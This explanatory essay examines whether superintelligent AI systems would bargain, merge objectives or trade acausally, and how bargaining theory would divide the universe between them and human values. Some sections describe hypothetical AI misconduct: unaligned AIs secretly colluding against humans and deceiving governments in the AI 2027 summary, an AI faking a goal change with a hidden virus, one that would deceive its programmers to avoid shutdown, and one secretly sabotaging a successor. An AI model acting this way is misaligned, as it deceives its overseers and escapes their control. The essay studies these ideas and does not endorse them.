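# Would superintelligent AI systems bargain with one another and give human values a share of the universe?

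## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

Several writers on AI safety and decision theory argue that superintelligent AI systems with different goals would bargain instead of fighting, and that human values could therefore end up with a share of the universe. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science, planning and persuasion. An aligned AI is a superintelligence that pursues human values, and an unaligned AI is one that pursues something else. The standard example of an unaligned AI is a machine whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips.

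In the simplest version of the claim, 1% of possible worlds get an aligned AI, 99% get an unaligned one, and each AI takes control of everything within reach. Without a bargain, human values receive everything in a few worlds and nothing in the rest. Under a bargain, every AI gives human values a small share of its own world, and in return the aligned AIs give up most of theirs. Both sides may prefer this, for the same reason that a hundred colleagues who each hold one of the hundred tickets in a raffle might agree to split the prize. Each prefers a guaranteed hundredth of the prize to a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning it all.

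The colleagues, though, agree before the draw, while the AI systems come into existence after it, in worlds that have no contact with one another. These differences cause most of the difficulty in the argument.

### Merging, and bargaining between worlds

Writers often treat two separate claims as one. The first is about AI systems that can meet. *Values handshakes*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, quotes an example from the essayist Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that makes paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that makes thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. In merging, also called a values handshake, two agents replace themselves with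 one agent whose objective combines both of theirs. Two bakeries do something similar when they become one company whose charter protects both founders' recipes, and Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began from a comparison with corporations.

The other claim is about AI systems in different possible worlds, which never meet and so cannot build a joint successor. Each would have to spend part of its own world on the other's goals, as if the two had merged. In *Even if we lose, we win*, Pi Rogers (2024) boldly claims that, given a 10% chance of aligned AI, the aligned AI and the paperclip maker would each turn their own worlds into one-tenth utopia and nine-tenths paperclips. LessWrong files that post under values handshakes, along with the example of paperclips and thumbtacks.

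An argument for merging gives little support to the cross-world claim. Two AIs that meet may be able to inspect each other's programming, and both have reason to fear a war. But an unaligned AI that already controls its whole world has nothing to fear from an aligned AI in another world, and no way to check on it. Merging also gives human values nothing unless one of the parties already cares about them. So what humanity gets after failing to align its AI depends mostly on whether the cross-world claim is true.

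The texts come largely from mailing lists and forums. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces these ideas to a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Dai's proposal appeared there in July 2008. Oesterheld (2017) began a related line of work with *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his objections in 2022. Rogers's post followed in January 2024 and Matolcsi's in September.

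### Why a small certain share can beat a large gamble

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that we can describe an agent's choices as maximising the expected number. For example, a diner who gives coffee 10, tea 6 and water 0 would choose tea over a coin toss between coffee and water, because the toss has an expected value of only 5.

Bargaining depends on how an agent's utility grows with its resources. Utility is linear if each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, as with empty bottles returned for a deposit. It is concave if each extra unit is worth less than the last, as with slices of pizza for a hungry person. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, half the universe gives it √0.5, or about 71%, of the value of the whole, while a linear agent would get 50%.

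If both agents can choose between a certain half and a coin toss for the whole, the linear agent is indifferent, since each option is worth 0.5 to it. The concave agent takes the half, which is worth about 0.71 to it, over the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. The ratio between the two values grows as the odds get longer. On the square-root scale, a certain 1% is worth ten times as much as a 1% chance of everything.

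Rogers shows how two such agents gain from a deal. Alice and Bob have $10 each, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of their bank balance (another concave function). A fair coin will give $10 to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails. If they do nothing, each faces an even chance of ending with $10 or $20, which has an expected utility of

½ log 10 + ½ log 20 = ½ log 200.

If they agree that the winner will give the loser $5, each is certain to end with $15, which has a utility of log 15 = ½ log 225. Both are better off, even though the total amount of money is unchanged, because each valued the gamble about as much as a certain $14.14.

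The bare coin toss is the disagreement point in this example, meaning what each party gets if they strike no bargain. In the sale of a flat, it is that the seller keeps the flat and the buyer keeps the money. For AIs in separate worlds, the natural candidate is that each keeps the whole of its own world. But Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that when nobody actually negotiates, it is unclear what should count as the outcome without a compromise.

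Both sides can gain from a deal even if only one has concave utility. A homeowner will pay more than her expected loss for fire insurance because a fire would ruin her, while the insurer covers thousands of houses and cares almost only about the average loss. Likewise, an unaligned AI with linear utility would be indifferent to a swap at fair odds but would accept one at odds in its favor, and if human values are concave, the aligned side can offer such odds and still gain. Matolcsi proposes terms of this kind, ten planets for one. Rogers adds that an AI with convex utility, for which each extra unit is worth more than the last, would not cooperate at all. That follows at fair odds, but some such AIs could still accept a deal if the odds were favorable enough to them.

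Some proposals for dealing with AI systems in this world use the same reasoning. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes the hope that a misaligned AI would make a deal rather than rebel if it preferred a guaranteed modest payout to a risky attempt to take over the world.

### Paying when the other side can no longer reward you

Alice and Bob could agree in person before the toss, but AIs in different worlds would need acausal trade, a bargain between agents that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does. For example, two sisters who have lost touch live in different countries, each near a grave that the other cares about. Each tends the nearby grave because she knows her sister well enough to expect her to do the same, and would stop if she expected otherwise. LessWrong's *acausal trade* also includes cases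 where an agent does not know that its partner exists and only assigns some probability to it.

Whether it is rational to keep one's side of such a trade depends on the theory of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a case that illustrates the differences. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to town if she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. Both are entirely selfish. The driver is extremely good at reading faces, so he rescues her only if he predicts that she will pay later. Once they reach town, he has no way to make her pay.

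Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act with the best effects. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe this as choosing the best spread of outcomes while holding fixed whatever is outside one's control. Once she was in town, the rescue would already have happened and paying could not cause it, so a causal reasoner would keep the money. She knows this in the desert, and the driver can see it in her face, so the driver leaves her there and she dies.

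Evidential decision theory doesn't require holding things fixed. Someone who follows it chooses the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Suppose two programs with identical code play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. As Treutlein explains, one program's choice is strong evidence about the other's, so an evidential reasoner cooperates with its copy. But a traveller who reasons this way still dies in the desert, because she would refuse to pay once in town. She can already see that she is there, so paying would give her no further evidence about whether the driver rescued her.

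Under updateless decision theory, she chooses the policy that looked best before she learned which world she is in. In the desert, the best policy is "pay if rescued", because it saves her life for $1,000. So she still pays once she reaches town, although she can see that the money no longer buys her anything.

An unaligned AI that has taken over is roughly in the position of the traveller in town. It can see which kind of world it is in, and giving human values a share will not cause an aligned AI elsewhere to make paperclips. A causal reasoner would therefore keep everything, but an updateless one might give up a share. An evidential reasoner might do so too, provided that the other worlds exist, that it cares about paperclips there, and that its choice is evidence about what the aligned AIs do. Rogers added the assumption about decision theory only after commenters pressed the point, and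 the assumption is contested. A referee for a philosophy journal was sceptical of functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless kind, and later published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the account is wrong and why it struggles to gain a hearing among academic philosophers.

Oesterheld started a line of work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, which also relies on evidential reasoning. It means cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. A voter reasons this way if she knows that her ballot will almost certainly not decide the election, but takes her decision to vote as a sign that thousands of people like her are voting too. This kind of cooperation depends on similarity between agents rather than on the prediction used in acausal trade. In Rogers's comparison, Alice and Bob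 would hand over the $5 without seeing each other's source code, because they assume that both run the same algorithm. Rogers doubts that this assumption would hold if Alice and Bob differed much.

### Credence and measure

The 1% in the opening example can mean two things. Suppose someone tosses an ordinary coin and covers it with a hand. Your credence in heads, which is how confident you are given what you know, is 50%. But the coin has already landed, and if it shows tails, your 50% credence doesn't mean that it shows heads somewhere else.

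A quantum coin is one whose result depends on something like the decay of an atom. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, it lands both ways, each in its own branch of history. The heads branch has half the measure, which is the weight a branch or world has in reality as a whole, as distinct from anyone's credence in it. A quantum toss therefore leaves a winner in each branch with something to give, whereas an ordinary toss may leave only one winner, whose counterpart is just a possibility that somebody had not yet ruled out.

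Matolcsi quotes Soares's warning that a 20% chance of success with AI is not the same as success in 20% of the branches that start from the present. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even if humans can't tell which way. Rogers accepts the distinction and says that the bargain holds only where the uncertainty is "environmental" (about which world one is in) rather than "logical" (about a fact that nobody has worked out yet).

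### The premises of the cross-world claim

For an unaligned AI to give human values a share on these grounds, four things have to be true together.

1. At least one side has concave utility. Otherwise spreading resources across worlds gains nobody anything, unless the worlds themselves suit different goals. LessWrong gives a toy case of that exception, in which one agent values time and the other space, and each may find itself in a world rich in what the other wants.

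2. The chance of aligned AI counts as bargaining power. Aligned AIs must control enough, in enough of reality, to make an offer worth an unaligned AI's attention. Rogers assumes in addition that aligned AIs outweigh "anti-aligned" ones, whose goals directly oppose human values and which might bargain for suffering.

3. Each side can predict the other. The aligned AI has to work out what unaligned AIs in other worlds want and whether they would pay, and they have to do the same for it. Rogers models this as full access to each other's source code, admits that this is an idealisation, and thinks real superintelligences would come close enough.

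4. Each keeps its part. No court or army reaches from one world into another, so an AI could collect the benefit of the other's generosity and give nothing back. The usual answer, which LessWrong sets out, is that a good enough predictor would foresee the cheating and withhold its own contribution. How much comfort that gives depends on how good the prediction is, and Rogers's own confidence in the whole argument stood at around 50%.

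## Why might AI systems merge their objectives?

Unlike AIs in separate worlds, AI systems that share a world can fight, sign a treaty, divide territory, exchange goods or build something together. Anyone arguing for merging their objectives has to show that it beats these alternatives, including ordinary trade, which already lets parties with different goals gain from one another.

### A merger without managers

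Dai starts from two companies that could both profit by cooperating, such as a brewery and the factory that makes its bottles. If they trade, they spend time haggling over the price and need lawyers in case a delivery fails. They also miss deals that would have suited both, because the bottle maker won't reveal how much spare capacity it has.

A merger removes much of this expense but raises agency costs, the costs of having someone act on another's behalf while having interests of their own. A manager in the merged company may pad a budget or hide bad news, so the owners must pay for auditors and bonuses for as long as the company exists.

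Dai thinks AIs could have the benefits of a merger without this permanent burden. He proposes that two AIs build a third, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. With equal weights, the new AI would score an outcome with 10 paperclips and 4 thumbtacks at 7, and one with 6 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks at 8, so it would choose the second. Nobody needs to supervise the new AI, because its own goal is to maximise the agreed mixture. Dai also has it average the original AIs' beliefs. If one gives a planet an 80% chance of holding iron and the other gives it 40%, the new AI would, with equal weights, start from 60%.

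The parent AIs still have to check that the new AI will pursue the agreed mixture, but only once, while they are building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. He doesn't explain why, but an existing AI could display one program and run another on hardware that its partner has never seen, whereas both parents can watch the new AI being built. Whether AIs could verify each other's code is a separate dispute. Even a perfect inspection of the new AI wouldn't show that both parents had handed over everything they owned.

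If merging is more efficient than trading for two AIs, it should also be more efficient for the merged AI and the next one it meets. Dai concludes that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton (a single agent with no rivals) that would maximise a weighted average of all the original AIs' utility functions.

Some minds may be unable to merge in this way. Dai suggests that if they can modify themselves, they could instead agree to each adopt the same combined utility function. That works as well as a merger as long as each can verify that the others made the change, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. But when only two such groups remain, there is no third party to verify the changes, so the process may stop just short of a singleton.

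Dai himself has reservations about the argument because it treats an intelligent agent as something that maximises a quantity, a view he had previously argued against. He tentatively suggests that an AI might first settle the goals that don't fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and then treat the rest as maximisation.

Less than two months later, he found a further difficulty. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) reports that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational successor and yet agree to merge into an irrational one. Suppose two evenly matched AIs both want a single object that they can't share. Each might accept a successor that tosses a coin for it. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the parents couldn't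 count on such an agent to toss the coin. AIs may therefore want to merge even where they wouldn't agree to build a successor that maximises a simple weighted average of their objectives.

### Fighting, dividing and trading

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander (2018) compares merging with war. In his example, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have 60-40 odds of winning. Each side risks destruction, and even the winner would have built weapons with resources that could have served its goal. A damaging war might also leave the winner too weak to resist a third AI. The losing superintelligence might do something terrible out of spite or strategy, perhaps even destroy the universe.

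The waste caused by war is enough on its own for both AIs to gain from a deal. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything they are fighting over, and that both have linear utility. If they fight, the paperclip AI can expect 60% of the remaining 80%, or 48% of the original total, and the thumbtack AI can expect 32%. Both would do better under a settlement that gives the paperclip AI 60% of the original total and the thumbtack AI 40%.

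Alexander adds that superintelligences might both foresee who would win, which would make the war pointless. But a peaceful settlement also needs some way to make the parties stick to it. Suppose the two AIs agreed to a 60-40 lottery instead of fighting, and the paperclip AI lost. It would still have a 60% chance of winning a war, and nothing to lose by starting one. Alexander assumes that the superintelligences trust each other, while Dai's proposal that they jointly build a successor is an attempt to make that trust unnecessary.

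A treaty that gives each AI half the universe would also avoid the war, but it might waste resources. Suppose region A can yield 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and region B can yield 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of each region, the paperclip AI makes 1 paperclip in its half of A and half a paperclip in its half of B, for a total of 1.5. The thumbtack AI likewise makes 1.5 thumbtacks. A merged AI that valued the two products equally would make only paperclips in A and only thumbtacks in B. It would produce 2 of each, a third more than under the treaty.

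But the AIs could get the same result through ordinary trade, without merging. The paperclip AI could swap its half of B for the thumbtack AI's half of A, so that it owned all of A and the thumbtack AI owned all of B.

So the case for merging depends on a merger being easier to enforce than a swap. After a swap, each AI has to guard its region against the other, and they may have to bargain again whenever a discovery changes which land suits which product. A merged AI has no internal border to guard, and Alexander notes that it could present a united front to any outside threat. Two AIs might reasonably stay separate and trade if a treaty were easy to police or a trustworthy successor were very hard to build.

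In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai judged it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans can, and gave merging as an example. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he suggested reducing coordination costs by using copies of a single AI instead. If the copies all served the same person, they could profitably run far larger parts of the economy than any company owns today. Copies share a purpose even if they have no explicit utility function, whereas two different AIs without explicit utility functions would have to work out what to average before they could merge.

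### Rewriting one's own goals

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine an idea close to Dai's self-modifying minds. An AI normally has a strong reason not to change its goals. For example, an AI that values paperclips would judge a switch to valuing thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal will usually produce more. The exception is when changing its goals would make other agents treat it better.

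Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Alice refuses because she expects the AI to break its word, as the driver in the desert expects of a causal reasoner. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to hate breaking promises, Alice would help, and the AI would do better even by its old standards. The traveller could get her ride in the same way, by letting the driver see her change her motives.

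Miller and colleagues expect an AI to rewrite its utility function when doing so would serve its original goals, when it cares how other agents treat it, and when those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI with no serious rivals would lack the usual reason to make such a change. They present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, because a more intelligent AI would be better at judging which changes to its goals would serve its original ones.

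They describe how such a change can go wrong in an alliance. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form a pact, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. The allies then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose a war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, whereas surrender would lead to 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War is worth 10 and surrender is worth 15 by the allies' new half-and-half standard, so both surrender. The former paperclip maker agreed to every step, yet it ends up choosing an outcome with no paperclips.

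The AI could have protected itself by adding a condition to the first rewrite that it would change again only if the change also served its original goal of making paperclips. But if the condition made it easier for the AI to drop its new concern for thumbtacks later, its ally would trust it less. An aligned AI that took on other goals to form an alliance would put human values in the same danger.

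An AI would gain even more if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that rewrites itself but first hides a virus that will later restore its old goals. Its allies would have to worry about this, and so would the rewritten AI, which by then wouldn't want its old goals back. Searching for hidden viruses makes the bargain less valuable. The joint successor Dai describes avoids some of the problem, since both of the AIs that create it can inspect it from the start.

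In the most extreme case that Miller and colleagues consider, many AIs compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. They suppose that each AI meets another every day in a game that rewards those that devote more of their utility function to winning over others. An AI that kept 10% of its utility function for paperclips would lose to one that kept 5%, which would lose to one that kept 1%. The survivors would have almost the same utility function and hardly any of their original goals. This assumes that the AIs fail to agree on a limit to the competition, but they might well agree on one if Dai is right about how easily AIs can coordinate. Miller and colleagues argue throughout from toy games and a short story, so they show what could happen under their assumptions but don't estimate how likely it is.

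Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, has warned that agreeing to merge utility functions makes an agent vulnerable. The parties have to choose a rule for combining their goals, and that rule affects who gains. One of them may also have rewritten itself beforehand to have greatly exaggerated preferences, so that a rule that counts strength of preference would give it nearly everything. In Critch's view, agents therefore need a way to decide whether to merge, and how far, before they add their utilities together. They also need to check that outsiders won't merge against them and overthrow the result.

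Miller and colleagues give a simple example of the same kind of manipulation. Two agents get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $100. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but if both agents have done this, neither gets anything. Dai's inspection would confirm that the successor has the agreed goals, but not whether its parents had changed their own goals beforehand to get a better deal.

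### A merger in a story

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains a merger much like Dai's. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart are both unaligned, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each encourages its own government to build up arms. In 2029 they propose that both countries end the arms race by replacing their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it to combine their own goals so that they won't have to fight each other, but the governments believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost all humans.

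An appendix explains how the two AIs could make the exchange without trusting each other. Both countries replace their chips and AIs gradually. If one side breaks the agreement when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI, as well as its adversary. Either side could hide a data centre full of old AIs, but once the successor ran on most of that side's machines, it would search for the data centre. Gradual replacement therefore partly solves the problem of parents that hold back assets. It protects the deal much less in the early weeks, when a side that cheats has few of its own machines to fight.

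The story illustrates a merger but gives no evidence that AIs would merge, since its writers decided what the AIs would do. They acknowledge that nobody can yet design such a successor. They think designing one would become easy once someone had worked out how to give a superintelligence the goals its designers intend.

In *AI 2027 Response*, the critic Gatlen expects AIs to take that problem seriously. An AI that couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals might refuse to build one or secretly do the work badly. Gatlen also finds the deal between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI implausible, because one is much stronger than the other and the negotiations would be difficult. Unequal strength needn't rule out a deal, since the weaker AI could settle for a smaller share. But if the stronger AI is also improving faster, it may prefer to wait until it no longer needs to offer anything.

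### What humans would get

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, which goes better for humans, the American developers shut down their unaligned AI and build an aligned one, Safer-4. The Chinese AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space because it and its American partners are the stronger side. Consensus-1 is also built in this ending, but here it enforces a division of property between AIs that keep their separate goals.

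In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an aligned AI, Elara-3, faces two unaligned AIs that have prepared conventional and biological weapons. The two had put their chance of taking over at only 10%, but they still obtain three quarters of space, because Elara-3 dreads the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. Humans and Elara-3 get the remaining quarter. The scenario isn't independent support for *AI 2027*, because its author took Consensus-1 from there. The author was also unsure whether the similar endings reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

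In these stories, as in Dai's proposal, human values get a share only if a powerful AI that already cares about them takes part in the bargain.

Humans might bargain for themselves while they still have power over an AI. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker with roughly human intelligence that fears its programmers will switch it off. It rewrites itself to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, later adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals, and then makes its code easier to read so that they can see it has really changed. But it would have preferred to deceive them and keep its old goals, so the programmers' safety depends on whether they can tell a real change from a fake one. The governments in the first ending of *AI 2027* had the power to refuse Consensus-1, but couldn't tell what its goals were.

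Miller and colleagues also mention a less direct reason for restraint. An AI that takes over the solar system may expect to meet equals from elsewhere one day, and they would learn something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth. Miller and colleagues don't estimate how much this would influence the AI.

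## How large a share would each side's values get?

In Dai's proposal, the successor AI maximises a weighted average of its parents' utility functions, while in Alexander's it makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. These can give different results, because a successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 may make no thumbtacks.

### Why a weighted sum?

The standard argument for a weighted sum comes from economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who judges what is good for a group. Suppose that each member and the observer choose as if maximising expected utility, and that whenever every member is indifferent between two prospects, the observer is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a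 constant. In the notation of Mongin (1994),

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u is the observer's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and b is a constant that affects no choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short proof about two people sharing fruit that applies equally well to two parent AIs and their successor. The AI version compares two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads gives both parents a good result and tails gives both nothing. In the second, heads gives only the paperclip AI its good result, and tails gives only the thumbtack AI its good result. Each parent has an even chance of its good result in both lotteries, so each is indifferent between them, and the successor must be too.

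If the successor values "nothing for both" at zero, its value for "both get their good result" must therefore equal the sum of its values for the paperclip AI's result alone and the thumbtack AI's result alone. When only the paperclip AI is affected, the successor has to rank the options as the paperclip AI would. Its value for each of those options must equal the paperclip AI's value multiplied by a constant, which is the weight.

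The *LessWrong* post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that would serve everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.) The post argues that if such an AI doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it could make a choice that everyone thinks is worse than some alternative.

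The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. If an AI started counting its paperclips in thousands, it would make the same choices, but its old weight would have a thousandth of the effect. A weight of 0.6 means something only once both scales are fixed, so in what follows the whole universe is worth 1 to each AI and none of it is worth 0, except where the utilities are logarithmic. Harsanyi was also asking what an impartial observer should want, not what two rivals would accept.

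### Weights are not shares

Suppose any piece of matter can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and let P and T be the shares of the universe that go to each, so that P + T = 1. If both AIs have linear utility, the successor maximises

0.6P + 0.4T.

A successor AI that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4 would fill the universe with paperclips, because each unit of resources moved from thumbtacks to paperclips adds 0.6 and takes away 0.4. The all-paperclip universe scores 0.6, while a 60-40 division scores 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The thumbtack AI would refuse to help build this successor because it would get nothing, whereas it could expect 32% of the universe from a war that destroyed a fifth of everything (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32).

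The thumbtack AI gets nothing if its weight is below one half and everything if its weight is above one half, so a somewhat larger weight that is still below one half wouldn't help it. At exactly one half, every division scores the same, so the successor has no reason to prefer one.

If the utilities are concave, the successor divides the universe between paperclips and thumbtacks. With square-root utilities, it maximises 0.6√P + 0.4√T, where P and T are the amounts of resources made into paperclips and thumbtacks. An extra unit is then worth 0.3/√P as paperclips and 0.2/√T as thumbtacks. These values are equal when P is 2.25 times T, so paperclips get 69% and thumbtacks 31%. With logarithmic utilities, an extra unit is worth 0.6/P or 0.4/T, and the shares are 60% and 40%. The shares equal the weights only in the logarithmic case.

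The differences are much larger when one side has a small weight, as human values probably would:

| Utility of both sides | Shares at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Shares at weights 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| Square root | 69% and 31% | 99.99% and 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 60% and 40% | 99% and 1% |

So a promise to give human values a weight of 1% in the successor's objective could mean they get a hundredth of the universe, a ten-thousandth or nothing.

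A linear successor may still make both products if some resources suit one of them better. With weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, it would make paperclips in region A of the earlier example but thumbtacks in region B, where 2 thumbtacks score 0.8 and 1 paperclip scores 0.6. Once the weight on paperclips passes two thirds, it makes paperclips in B as well, so a tiny change in the weights around that point takes the thumbtack AI from 2 thumbtacks to none.

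The parties would do better to agree on the outcome first and then work out the weights. If both have square-root utilities and want a 60-40 division, weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 will produce it. If both have linear utilities and the resources are interchangeable, no weights will reliably produce that division, so the parties need another method.

### A lottery, a division or a product

One method is a lottery in which paperclips have a 60% chance of winning. The AIs then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. An AI whose utility is linear in paperclips values this lottery as much as a guaranteed 60% of the universe.

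Some pairs of agents can reach a settlement only by leaving the outcome to chance. A commenter on the Harsanyi post imagines one agent that gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another that feels the same about staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning a war. Any guaranteed division of the universe gives at least one of them a utility of 0, whereas a fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance of success. As Dai found, they couldn't count on a rational successor to toss the coin, but they can toss it themselves before they build one. Another participant accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents would make the whole compromise themselves and the AI they built wouldn't embody their joint preferences.

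A lottery would be a poor bargain for human values if they have diminishing returns to resources. With a 1% chance of winning, humanity would almost certainly end up with nothing.

The AIs could instead divide the universe and each pursue its own goal in its own part. Linear AIs can get exactly 60% and 40% this way without agreeing on a joint objective, but they again have to guard a border, and they must trade to use each region well.

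A third method is to maximise a product such as P^0.6 × T^0.4. The logarithm of this product is 0.6 log P + 0.4 log T, so the shares are again 60% and 40%. Neither side can end up with nothing, because a zero for either makes the product zero.

A successor that always maximised the product of the two sides' gains could act against the wishes of both its parents. Suppose it can either give each side a certain 45% of the universe and waste the rest, or toss a coin to decide which side gets everything. Parents who value resources linearly would both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 50%. The successor would choose the certain 45%, because one side gets nothing however the coin lands, which makes the product zero. The parents can avoid this by maximising the product of their own expected gains only once, when they choose what kind of successor to build.

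### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash used a product in this way. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational parties should each expect to gain from an opportunity to cooperate. He represented each possible agreement by the pair of utilities it would give them, and he allowed them to settle by lottery. He then required the solution to meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: no other available agreement is better for both.
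- Scale invariance: the agreement stays the same if one party measures its utility in different units.
- Symmetry: if the two parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

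(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

In his proof, Nash measures both utilities from the disagreement point and chooses the units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement could produce a product larger than 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has the point (1, 1) on its edge. If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would require the parties to choose (1, 1). By independence, they must also choose it from the smaller set of available agreements.

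In the war that destroys a fifth of the resources, the disagreement point is 0.48 for the paperclip AI and 0.32 for the thumbtack AI. With linear utilities, they maximise (P − 0.48)(T − 0.32) subject to P + T = 1. The product is largest when they split the remaining 0.2 equally, which gives the paperclip AI 0.58 and the thumbtack AI 0.42. The product is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096 for Alexander's 60-40 mix.

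Under Nash's rule, the AIs split equally whatever they save by avoiding war, so the more destructive a war would be, the closer their shares are to equal. If a war would destroy everything, they would get half each, whatever their odds of winning. Even an AI with a 1% chance of winning would get 10.8% of the universe if the war would destroy a fifth of it. But an aligned AI that weak might be unable to do so much damage. If fighting it would destroy only a thousandth of the universe, it would get about 1%. The equal split also depends on Nash's symmetry condition, which he took to express equal skill at bargaining.

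The concave utility of human values makes a deal attractive but weakens their bargaining position. Suppose an aligned AI has square-root utility, an unaligned AI has linear utility, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Under Nash's rule, they maximise √h × (1 − h), where h is the share for human values, which gives h = 1/3. The aligned AI gets less than half because the first few galaxies matter so much to it that it would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing them.

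Other reasonable conditions lead to other divisions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that, roughly, a party should never lose when its own opportunities improve. Their axioms also have a unique solution, in which each party's gain over the disagreement point is the same fraction of the most it could have gained if the other party had gained nothing.

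Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives 0.58 and 0.42 in the war example, because each AI could gain at most 0.2. In the square-root example, it raises the aligned AI's share from 33% to 38%, the point at which √h equals 1 − h. But the rule can favour the unaligned side. Suppose both sides have linear utility, except that human values gain nothing from more than half the universe, and both sides again get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule would still give each side half, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give human values only a third, because their maximum possible gain is half the other side's.

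### Gaining from threats

Nash's 1950 model covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, so it doesn't apply to AIs that can attack each other. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role.

For two linear AIs dividing a universe, Nash's rule gives the paperclip AI a share of

½ × (1 + its own fallback − the thumbtack AI's fallback).

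Each AI can therefore gain by making disagreement worse for the other, even if it would also lose something itself, as long as the other would lose more. Suppose the thumbtack AI builds a device that would make the paperclip AI lose a further 0.2 if they failed to agree, and that the thumbtack AI would gain nothing by using it. The disagreement point moves from 0.48 for the paperclip AI and 0.32 for the thumbtack AI to 0.28 and 0.32, and the bargain moves to 0.48 and 0.52. The thumbtack AI, though weaker, now gets the larger share without ever having to use the device.

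The paperclip AI might doubt the threat, since the thumbtack AI would gain nothing by carrying it out after talks failed. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give Nash's extended solution a firmer basis and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly.

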